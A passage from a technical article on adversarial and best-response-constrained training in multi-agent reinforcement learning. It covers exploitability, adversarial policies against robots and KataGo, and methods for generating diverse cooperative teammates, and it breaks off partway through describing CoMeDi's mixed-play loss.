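# Best-response constraints in adversarial training of multi-agent policies

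## Best responses, worst cases and how exploitability is measured

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and learn by trial and error to collect more reward. An agent trained with one set of partners often does badly with another. One remedy is adversarial training, in which a second learner, the adversary, searches for behaviour that lowers the first agent's reward, and the first agent learns to cope with it. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) points out that this technique has succeeded mostly in competitive games. In a cooperative game, an unconstrained adversary can simply sabotage the shared task. A best-response constraint limits the adversary to policies that would be the best possible play with at least one partner. Judging whether this constraint helps requires a few definitions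 from game theory and some care in interpreting measured scores.

### Games, policies and returns

In a two-player game, player 1 is the trained agent, whose robustness we want to measure. It follows a policy $\pi$, which sets the probability of each action based on what the agent has observed. Player 2 follows a partner policy $\sigma$. The players' expected total rewards over all steps are $U_1(\pi,\sigma)$ and $U_2(\pi,\sigma)$, usually with later rewards discounted. $U$ without a subscript means $U_1$, the trained agent's return.

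Games differ in how the two returns relate:

- In a zero-sum game $U_2=-U_1$. In two-player poker, one player wins exactly the chips that the other loses.
- In a common-payoff game $U_1=U_2$. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe two strangers who each pick one of ten levers without talking; both get 1 point if they pick the same lever, and nothing otherwise.
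- In a mixed-motive game the interests overlap in part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector takes 5 while the cooperator gets 0.

A best response to $\sigma$ is any policy that earns its player the highest expected return against $\sigma$:

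$$\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)=\arg\max_{\pi}U(\pi,\sigma).$$

The only best response to a partner who always pulls lever 3 is to pull lever 3. If the partner picks at random, every policy earns 0.1, so all of them are best responses.

Most agents learn through self-play, in which policies train together and adapt to each other. Cross-play pairs policies from separate training runs. If two agents settled on lever 3 in one run and two others settled on lever 7 in another, each original pair scores 1, but a mixed pair scores 0.

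### The worst case over a class of partners

Robustness needs a statement of which partners count. For a class $C$ of partner policies, the worst-case return of $\pi$ is

$$W_C(\pi)=\min_{\sigma\in C}U(\pi,\sigma).$$

Adding partners to $C$ can never raise this number, since every earlier partner is still available. In the lever example, if $C$ contains only the partner who pulls lever 3, the trained agent can secure 1. Adding a partner who pulls lever 4 lowers this to 0.5, which the agent secures by pulling each of the two levers half the time. With partners for all ten levers, the figure is 0.1. If $C$ includes a partner who pulls no lever, every policy, good or bad, has a worst case of 0.

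Minimax training puts no limit on the class. With $\Pi$ for the set of all policies of the other player, its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma\in\Pi}U(\pi,\sigma)=\max_{\pi}W_\Pi(\pi).$$

In a two-player zero-sum game this quantity has a special standing. By the minimax theorem it makes no difference which player commits to a policy first: $\max_\pi\min_\sigma U=\min_\sigma\max_\pi U=v^*$, and $v^*$ is the value of the game. Exploitability is then the distance by which a policy falls short of it in the worst case:

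$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi)=v^*-W_\Pi(\pi).$$

Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, has value 0. A player who always shows rock has a worst case of −1 and so an exploitability of 1, while a player who mixes the three moves evenly has an exploitability of 0. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages the shortfall from the game's value $v^*$ over both player positions. The game's value to one player is the negative of its value to the other, so the two values cancel and the average can be computed without knowing $v^*$.

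Exploitability has a second meaning outside zero-sum games. *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on finding equilibria, defines it as how much players can gain by changing strategy on their own. Two agents that both pull lever 3 have zero exploitability by this definition, because neither can earn more by switching levers alone. Yet either agent earns nothing with a new partner that pulls lever 4. Because the measure scores a pair of policies together, it doesn't show how robust one policy is to a class of new partners.

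A related quantity corrects for partners with whom nobody could do well. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, define cooperative regret as the return a partner achieves with its own best response minus the return it achieves with the trained agent:

$$\mathrm{CR}(\pi,\sigma)=U(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma).$$

The partner who walks away from the levers causes no regret. Often, though, no policy can achieve zero regret against every partner. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two agents must each fetch one of two objects at the same moment, and they succeed only if they fetch different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, so no single policy is a best response to both.

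### What a failed attack proves

Computing $W_\Pi$ exactly means finding a true best response for the opponent. That is hopeless in a game such as two-player no-limit poker, with its roughly $10^{160}$ decision points. Researchers freeze the trained agent instead and train an attacker against it, which turns the problem into ordinary single-agent learning. Suppose the attacker ends up with policy $\hat\sigma$. Then

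$$W_\Pi(\pi)\le U(\pi,\hat\sigma),\qquad \mathrm{Expl}(\pi)\ge v^*-U(\pi,\hat\sigma),$$

because $\hat\sigma$ is one of the policies over which the minimum runs. (The measured return is an average over a finite number of games, so in practice the bound carries sampling error as well.) A successful attack therefore proves a weakness. A failed one proves that this attacker, with this amount of training, found nothing.

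In poker, the best response to some very simple players is known, so an attacker's winnings can be compared with it. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an attacker that looks one action ahead and assumes that both players will only check or call afterwards. They ran it under three different restrictions against the same bot, which calls every bet whatever its cards, so the differences in winnings came from the restrictions and not from the bot. The best response to this bot waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win, which earns about 50 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). The attacker won 0 when it could only fold or call. It won 34 when pot-sized and all-in bets were allowed from the start, because it bet everything as soon as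 its chances passed one half, which was too early. It won 49 when it had to call through the first two rounds.

The results for serious bots suggest that match scores are a poor guide to exploitability. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the margins in matches among the top three entrants were below 0.024 big blinds per hand. The same crude attacker won several big blinds per hand from the competition bots it faced, including the second- and third-placed ones. By comparison, a bot that immediately folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand.

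Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-built attacker with one that combines search and learning. In Leduc poker, a toy version small enough for exact computation, it recovered 93 per cent of the true exploitability of a weak learned agent. In chess, the attacker beat an early checkpoint of an AlphaZero-style agent, saved after 50,000 training batches, but found no weakness in checkpoints from 100,000 batches onward. The researchers think this is probably because the attacker never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. The result is not good evidence that the agent was strong, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

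Exploitability is also a coarse measure in such games. A chess player who always resigns and a strong player with one losing line are both maximally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues suggest recording how much training an attack needs. In Go, they found their attack always succeeded but took much longer when the agent had more time to search.

When adversaries are restricted to a class $C$, an attack bounds $W_C$ only if the attacker belongs to $C$. For example, a saboteur's success doesn't show how an agent would perform with partners who are trying to do the task.

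### Three measures in use

The experiments on cooperative and mixed-motive games use three measures: return under a trained attack, cross-play between independent training runs, and return with held-out partners, which took no part in training.

For two separately trained pairs, $\pi_a=(\pi_a^1,\pi_a^2)$ and $\pi_b=(\pi_b^1,\pi_b^2)$, the cross-play score in a common-payoff game averages the two ways of mixing them:

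$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_a,\pi_b)=\tfrac12\left[U(\pi_a^1,\pi_b^2)+U(\pi_b^1,\pi_a^2)\right].$$

Hu and colleagues used cross-play to test agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum of 25 points in which players cannot see their own cards. Agents from a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. They describe cross-play as an easy-to-run proxy for performance with unfamiliar partners, because agents that fail with others trained by the same method are unlikely to play well with agents from elsewhere, let alone people.

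The converse is less certain, since the siblings share all their code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested part of this concern in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by writing 22 variants of one algorithm, Other-Play, which trains an agent beside partners that see the game under a random relabelling of its symmetric parts. They discarded the eleven variants that played poorly even with themselves and paired the rest. The average score was 4.89 between runs of the same variant and 4.85 between variants, a gap well within the error. This is reassuring for one algorithm in one game, but it doesn't show how such agents do with partners from a different algorithm. Low cross-play is also ambiguous when a method trains for it. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh describe agents that learn to recognise an unfamiliar partner and then deliberately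 spoil the game. Such agents recognise their own partner by an early signal called a handshake.

Testing with held-out partners comes closest to the situation that matters, if the partners are varied enough. Wang and colleagues use 9 to 13 partners per task. Some are trained by reinforcement learning with different seeds and rewards, some are produced by a method that seeks diversity, and some are written by hand. Wang and colleagues then scale each score by an estimate of the best achievable score with that partner.

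An agent's worst-case return with one population of partners may not hold for another, even when both are built the same way. In a cooking game, Villin and colleagues trained a minimax agent for its worst case over a known population. Its worst-case return was 225 with that population but 66 with a hidden one, which they had built by the same method from a different random seed. An agent trained on a uniform mix of the same partners fell from 97 to 34, so the minimax agent still did better with the hidden population.

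All three measures are upper bounds on $W_C$, since an average over partners, or a minimum over a few of them, cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole class. A lower bound requires an assumption about future partners. Villin and colleagues prove that if each real partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than $\epsilon$ in total in every state, the trained agent's return changes by less than $\epsilon T^2 r/2$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $r$ the largest reward in one step. In their three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with $\epsilon=0.5$ and $r=5$, this limit is 11.25 points, while their agent's worst-case return was 3, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. The measured worst case on new partners was still 3.

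### Why an unrestricted adversary stops working

In a zero-sum game, lowering the trained agent's return $U_1$ is the same as raising the adversary's return $U_2$, so an adversary that minimises $U_1$ is a best response to the trained agent. In a common-payoff game, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are equal, so an adversary trained to lower its teammate's return is also trained to lower its own, and the surest way to do that is to refuse to work or to obstruct the task. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, meaning behaviour that an added training objective induces and that goes against the agent's own reward in the underlying game.

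In one small cooperative matrix game, the adversary has an action, E, that takes a point from both players whatever the trained agent does, so the adversary always plays E. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) gives a version with movement, in which the episode ends if an agent leaves a fixed boundary. An agent rewarded for doing badly with unfamiliar partners can walk out without learning a different way of doing the task.

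A policy cannot learn from such an adversary. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by making actions that led to higher returns more probable. If $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the same for every $\pi$, no action leads to a higher return than any other, and the gradient is zero. Villin and colleagues meet the same problem with an adversary that only chooses partners from a fixed list. They either train on regret, which is zero for a partner with whom every policy scores the same, or assume that at least two policies score differently with each partner on the list.

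A harmful partner can still be a poor training partner even if it doesn't sabotage itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the worst partner always defected, which is not self-sabotage because defecting raises the defector's own score. Worst-case training paired the agent with this partner so consistently that it learned to defect and never learned how to respond to a cooperator. The agent secured 3 points, the score for three rounds of mutual defection, but its largest regret was 9, compared with 3.79 for an agent trained on regret.

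The damage an unrestricted adversary does depends on how much it can block the task. Wang and colleagues trained agents against teammates that minimise return in six cooperative tasks. Of the methods they compared, this one performed worst in the two tasks where neither player can score without the other's help, and best in a kitchen task where each cook can prepare a dish alone.

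## Unconstrained adversaries in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, an adversary cannot lower the trained agent's return without raising its own, so researchers have trained adversaries in these games without any restriction. The attacks work very well, but using them to make an agent robust has proved harder.

### Attacks on simulated robots

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, took simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, froze them, and trained new opponents to beat them. As in the attacks described earlier, freezing one player leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. Let $T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$ be the probability that the game moves from state $s$ to $s'$ when the players take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. If player 1 always follows $\pi$, the adversary faces

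$$T_\pi(s'\mid s,a_2)=\mathbb{E}_{a_1\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)\right],$$

so the trained agent has become part of the environment. Gleave and colleagues used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and gave the adversary a reward only at the end of each game: positive for a win, negative for a loss or tie. The adversary could sample the frozen agent's actions but had no access to its network weights.

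In one of the four games, *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The others are a penalty shoot-out and two kinds of sumo, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". The frozen agents had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against older versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent as many.

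The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of its games against the runner, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner, which observes its opponent's joints, fell over without any contact. To confirm that these observations caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games but lost 78 per cent of its games to the ordinary blocker. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

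If the runner and its ordinary opponent had been in equilibrium, no blocker could have won more often against the runner than the ordinary one, which won 47 per cent of the time. An adversarial blocker did win more often, so self-play had not reached equilibrium, even though the runner coped with a range of normal opponents.

The attack had limits in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead, and won 62 and 45 per cent of its matches against two of the three humanoid wrestlers, less than the best ordinary opponents did. It did much worse in matches between ants, whose joint positions give the adversary only 15 numbers to manipulate in its opponent's observations, compared with 24 for humanoids.

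Gleave and colleagues also tried to defend the runner by continuing to train it against the adversary that beat it. This cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a runner retrained only against the adversary could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. One retrained against both kept most of its skill, losing 57 per cent of its games to the ordinary blocker, up from 48. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, new adversaries beat them at least as often as the first had beaten the original, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over them.

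### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

These robots performed below human level, so their weaknesses might have reflected a general lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses each move by combining a neural network with a tree search. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

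The adversary used the same kind of network and search as KataGo, but it learned only from its own moves in games against a frozen KataGo, and during search it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, training started against early versions and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

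The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo's. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. Wang and colleagues then manually added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. Against this version, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

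They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a different adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It also won 97 per cent of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

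These figures give a lower bound on exploitability. If each player takes each colour half the time, the game is symmetric and its value is 0. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, losing 97 per cent of games gives a return of −0.94, so KataGo at 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. At 10 million visits the bound is 0.44. Extra search helps, but few users would accept the amount of computation this requires.

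The ring-building adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. This cycle matters because some researchers had argued that, in games such as Go, rock-paper-scissors relations among weak players fade as skill increases, so a player who beats a champion should also beat a novice. Humans can use the adversary's strategy too. A Go expert on the adversary's research team learned it from game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

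### Adversarial training as a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the program, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94 per cent of 2,000 games, according to the project's results page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

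In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the defending agent played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved agent. The second was a new Go program built on a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suspected that its convolutional network, which processes the board through local patterns, caused it to misjudge large rings of stones.

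The table gives Tseng and colleagues' figures, including their revised estimate of the compute used for the original attack. The adversary always searched with 600 visits. The last column is the compute used to produce the adversary, including the networks it started from, divided by the compute used to produce the trained agent.

| Trained agent | Adversary | Agent's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
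|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new attack without rings | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | same adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Agent after nine rounds | adversary from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
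| Agent after nine rounds | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer program | original ring attack | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Transformer program | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer program's compute ratios look high because its own training was short. Retraining the adversary cost less than training the program did.

In the arms race, each version of the agent quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against its training adversary at 256 visits. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, so the agent wasn't cycling between strategies, but its defences didn't extend to the next variant. All the adversaries in the series captured a ring, and they differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. A human player finds these differences subtle and defends against each variant in the same way.

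The defences did make the agents harder to attack. The separately trained adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096, and its training had stopped making progress. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the compute an attacker needs. An attacker can always reach a 50 per cent win rate by repeating the agent's own training, so the best achievable figure is about 100 per cent of the agent's training compute. Adversaries trained with between 5 and 26 per cent of that compute beat the defended agents.

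Hardening also made the agent weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo from which the arms race began won 66 per cent of its games against the hardened agent. In theory, a zero-sum game does not require this trade-off, because an equilibrium policy is both strong and unexploitable.

Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play itself, because an opponent that reasons exactly as the agent does may never create the positions that the agent misjudges. Their arms race added other opponents, but the agent faced only a few variants because finding each new attack took so much computation. Overall, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

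### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ju et al., in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and cut the original attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. However, they measured this against Wang and colleagues' existing adversary, and the transformer program in the table shows that such a result may mean little once the adversary retrains.

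Tseng and colleagues had named PSRO as a promising alternative to self-play. It keeps a growing pool of policies and trains each new one as a best response to a mixture of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests PSRO and league training in the fighting game Street Fighter. In league training, some members of the pool specialise in exploiting the rest. Both methods produced agents that were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained by single-player PPO, but a newly trained attacker still learned to beat every agent more than half the time. The researchers conclude that none of the agents was even close to equilibrium. If the two sides are evenly matched, a win rate above one half rules out exact equilibrium, but an agent's distance from equilibrium depends on how far above one half the attacker's win rate is.

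Some evidence also favours plain self-play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a large study by Rudolph and colleagues, who measured exploitability on standard benchmark games with hidden information. They argue that well-tuned, general-purpose policy-gradient methods do as well as specialised game-theoretic ones, or better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes attackers trained against successive checkpoints of a self-play agent in a small three-player version of Liar's Poker. The attackers' winnings fell to about 0.25 units a round as the agent's training went on. Self-play was probably removing weaknesses, although the winnings could also have fallen because the attackers were too weak to find the ones that remained.

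None of these later experiments tests a defended Go program against a freshly trained adversary, so they don't overturn the 2024 result. The problem also appears in games with more players. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that simple retraining gave little protection against attacks by a third party in the environment.

### Why a best-response constraint changes nothing here

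All these adversaries were free to use any policy. Requiring them to be a best response to some policy of the trained agent's player would have made no difference to the worst case. Write $\mathrm{BR}_2(\pi)$ for player 2's best responses to $\pi$. Since $U_2=-U_1$,

$$\arg\min_\sigma U_1(\pi,\sigma)=\arg\max_\sigma\left[-U_1(\pi,\sigma)\right]=\arg\max_\sigma U_2(\pi,\sigma)=\mathrm{BR}_2(\pi).$$

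The constraint requires some policy $\pi'$ with $\sigma\in\mathrm{BR}_2(\pi')$, and $\pi'=\pi$ will do.

The constraint can still exclude some policies. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "forfeit", which loses to the other three and draws only with itself. Forfeiting is never a best response, so the constraint forbids it, but no adversary playing to win would choose it anyway. The minimum over the permitted policies therefore equals the minimum over all policies, and exploitability stays the same. Lauffer and colleagues likewise observe that their constrained version of adversarial training reduces to the ordinary kind in zero-sum games.

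A best response also needn't look competent. The blocker on the ground seems to have given up, but it gets a higher reward against this runner by lying there than it would by standing and blocking. The same is true of the ring-building Go player. The constraint requires only that a policy be the best available against one opponent, however it fares against others.

A second advantage of zero-sum games for training is that an equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ earns at least the value $v^*$ against every adversary. So if an adversary holds the trained agent below $v^*$, $\pi^*$ would do better against that adversary, and the agent has something to learn. The Go agents struggled because what they learned from one adversary didn't carry over to the next.

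With shared rewards, $U_2=U_1$ and the proof fails at its second equality. The minimising policy is then the adversary's worst response to $\pi$, so $\pi'=\pi$ no longer satisfies the constraint unless all of the adversary's policies score the same against $\pi$. Some other $\pi'$ might satisfy it, but often none does. In Lauffer and colleagues' matrix game, the adversary's other two actions, C and D, always give a higher reward than the sabotaging action E, so E is not a best response to any policy of the trained agent.

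In mixed-motive games, minimizing the victim's payoff is not generally the same as maximizing one's own, though both objectives can lead to the same policy. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting does the most harm to the other player and is also the best response. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a collaborative setting such as driving, where a good driver has no sure defence against someone willing to crash.

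## Cooperative populations trained to score badly with each other

Some researchers apply adversarial pressure across a population of teammates. Each teammate must score well with its own partner and badly with the other teammates' partners. A teammate that never cooperates would score badly with its own partner too, so in principle the population contains no outright saboteurs. The researchers then train the final agent with all of these teammates, hoping to expose it to every convention (a workable but arbitrary way of sharing the task) that an unfamiliar partner might use.

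### High self-play, low cross-play

Take $K$ pairs, each made up of a teammate $\sigma_i$ and its intended partner $\pi_i$. In their simplest form, these methods look for the population that maximises

$$\sum_{i}U(\pi_i,\sigma_i)-w\sum_{i\neq j}U(\pi_j,\sigma_i).$$

The first sum is self-play, the second is cross-play, and the weight $w>0$ sets how much low cross-play counts. Suppose one pair in the lever game has settled on lever 3. A second pair that also pulls lever 3 earns 1 in self-play but loses $2w$ for the two mixed pairings, whereas a second pair that pulls lever 7 also earns 1 but loses nothing.

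Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, call their version BRDiv. They put the returns into a $K\times K$ matrix, where $C_{ij}$ is what teammate $i$ and partner $j$ earn together. BRDiv adds up the diagonal. For every entry off the diagonal, it then adds the amounts by which that entry falls short of the diagonal entry in its row and the one in its column. Collecting the terms gives

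$$(2K-1)\sum_i C_{ii}-2\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij},$$

which is the objective above with $w=2/(2K-1)$, or 2/3 for two pairs.

LIPO (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) trains the whole population at once. According to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, it penalises each member only for its cross-play with the most compatible other member. ADVERSITY (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to Hanabi.

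Older methods rewarded teammates for acting differently, but two cooks can do the same job by different routes, and a partner who suits one will suit the other. Rahman and colleagues call such differences superficial, because one best response serves both teammates. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* illustrates the problem with a game in which many sequences of moves lead to one payoff and exactly one sequence leads to another. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh almost always got two conventions that led to the first payoff when they rewarded different behaviour, but reliably got one convention for each payoff when they penalised cross-play.

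They also derive the objective from a measure of coverage. Let $S$ be the average, over the partners an agent might meet, of the return from the best-matching convention in the population. Adding a new convention $\pi_n$ raises $S$ by at least

$$p(\pi_n)\left[U(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\max_{k<n}U(\pi_n,\pi_k)\right],$$

where $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability of meeting a partner who plays $\pi_n$, and $U(\pi_n,\pi_k)$ is the return when one player follows each convention. The bracket is self-play minus the highest cross-play. But the training objective keeps the bracket and drops $p(\pi_n)$, so a convention that nobody would ever use can score as well as a common one.

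### Minimum coverage sets

Low cross-play is only a stand-in for what the trained agent needs, which is to have a good reply to any teammate. Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, start from that need. A coverage set is a set of policies for the trained agent that includes a best response to every possible teammate:

$$\forall\sigma\in\Pi\;\;\exists\pi\in\mathrm{CS}:\quad U(\pi,\sigma)=\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\sigma).$$

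The full definition requires this from every point in the game, not just the start. A minimum coverage set stops being a coverage set if any member is removed. For the ten levers, it consists of ten policies, each pulling a different lever. Without the policy for lever 3, the set has no best response to a partner who always pulls lever 3.

An agent that can play every member of this set has a best response to any teammate, but it must still work out which one to use. In the earlier example of two agents that fetch different objects at the same moment, the coverage set has two members, and an agent that meets its teammate only once has no time to choose between them. Rahman, Cui and Stone deal with this in their experiments by letting the trained agent remember earlier episodes with the same teammate.

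Checking every possible teammate is out of the question, so they search for $K$ pairs that maximise total self-play, $\sum_i U(\pi_i,\sigma_i)$, subject to two constraints for all $i\neq j$:

$$U(\pi_j,\sigma_i)+\tau\le U(\pi_i,\sigma_i),\qquad U(\pi_i,\sigma_j)+\tau\le U(\pi_i,\sigma_i).$$

The first constraint requires $\pi_i$ to be the best reply to $\sigma_i$ among the policies found, and the second requires $\sigma_i$ to be the best teammate for $\pi_i$. The small margin $\tau$ rules out duplicates. The L-BRDiv algorithm gives each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which grows while the population violates the constraint and shrinks towards zero when the population more than satisfies it. BRDiv uses the same fixed weight throughout.

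The difference matters in a game they call Weighted Cooperative Reaching, where two agents walk to the corners of a grid and their reward depends on which corners they reach:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **C** | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The minimum coverage set has four members, one for each corner. A population of four pairs that covers all the corners has a total self-play score of 36 and a total cross-play score of 48. A population with two pairs that meet at A and two that meet at B scores 40 on each. The second population has higher self-play and lower cross-play, so BRDiv's objective ranks it above the full set for every positive $w$, even though an agent trained on it never plays with a teammate who heads for C or D. L-BRDiv's constraints rule out the duplicates and allow all four corners, since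 6 is less than 8.

In the corner game, L-BRDiv was the only method tested that found all four members of the coverage set. In a repeated matrix game, it found all three members, while BRDiv and LIPO found two. In a foraging game where the members are the six orders in which two agents can collect three objects, it found five of the six in three runs and four in the fourth run. Agents trained with L-BRDiv's teammates also received significantly more reward in these three games when paired with hand-written partners. In a version of the corner game where mismatched corners give no reward, all the methods found the full set, and BRDiv's agents did slightly better.

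### Handshakes

A teammate can score high in self-play and low in cross-play just by recognising its partner, without having a convention of its own. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh give an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it. At the start, the blue cook puts a plate down in an odd place. Its partner, the green cook, has learned to pick the plate up. If the plate moves, blue cooks normally for the rest of the game. If the plate stays, blue obstructs the kitchen.

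This handshake takes a second or two in self-play and brings cross-play scores close to zero. After the signal, both populations may share the work in the same way, but they still count as incompatible under the objective. The difference between them would disappear if blue kept cooking without the signal. In the coverage bound, $p(\pi_n)$ is tiny, because few people would wreck a kitchen when their partner doesn't move a plate.

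Handshakes are possible whenever the agent's observations differ between self-play and cross-play, which can happen by the second time step. Rahman, Cui and Stone point out that partners that use handshakes are bad for training, because the trained agent gets a high return only if it happens to perform the intended partner's sequence of actions while exploring. Even so, they argue against ruling out self-sabotaging teammates, because a real teammate might behave that way. In their experiments, they avoided the problem by removing information about the teammate from the agents' observations, which they say makes self-sabotage impossible.

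### Reinterpreting beliefs in Hanabi

ADVERSITY tackles handshakes by making cross-play histories look as though they could have come from self-play. Hanabi suits this because players can't see their own cards, so what a player has observed is consistent with many different deals and intentions. Without a fix, agents trained to do badly with an existing policy learned to play unplayable cards on purpose, which ends the game quickly.

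Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh describe the repair, and *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* adds that it relies on a learned belief model, which estimates the hidden state of the game and the partner's behaviour from what a player has seen. In outline:

1. The new agent plays with a partner from the existing policy and records its own observations and actions.
2. The belief model finds situations in which the agent's own self-play partner could have produced the same record.
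3. ADVERSITY draws one of these situations and builds a fictitious stretch of play from it.
4. The agent trains on the fictitious play, so any given observation is as likely to mean self-play as cross-play.

Suppose a stranger points out the agent's only red card to mean "keep this", but under the agent's own convention the same hint might mean "play this now". The belief model replaces the stranger's real situation with one in which the agent's usual partner would have given that hint. A policy that responded to the hint by deliberately losing would then also deliberately lose games with its usual partner.

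Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh credit ADVERSITY with very strong results in Hanabi, but the method depends on hidden information. In ordinary Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen. If a plate lies where no self-play partner would have left it, no self-play history leads to that state, and hidden information can't explain it. ADVERSITY also has to train several belief models as the population grows, which takes more computation.

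### Mixed-play

For fully visible games, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh make self-play pass through the suspicious states. Their algorithm, CoMeDi, trains conventions one at a time. The first comes from ordinary self-play. For each later convention $\pi_n$, CoMeDi plays it with all the earlier ones, picks the most compatible, $\pi^*$, and collects three kinds of game: self-play, cross-play with $\pi^*$, and mixed-play. A mixed-play game of $T$ steps runs as follows:

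1. Draw a switching time $t$ at random from 1 to $T$.
2. Until $t$, choose each player's action at every step from either $\pi_n$ or $\pi^*$ at random. Store none of this.
3. From $t$ on, let both players follow $\pi_n$, and store these steps as if the game had started there.

The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal L(\pi_n)=-J(\pi_n,\pi_n)+\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)-\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

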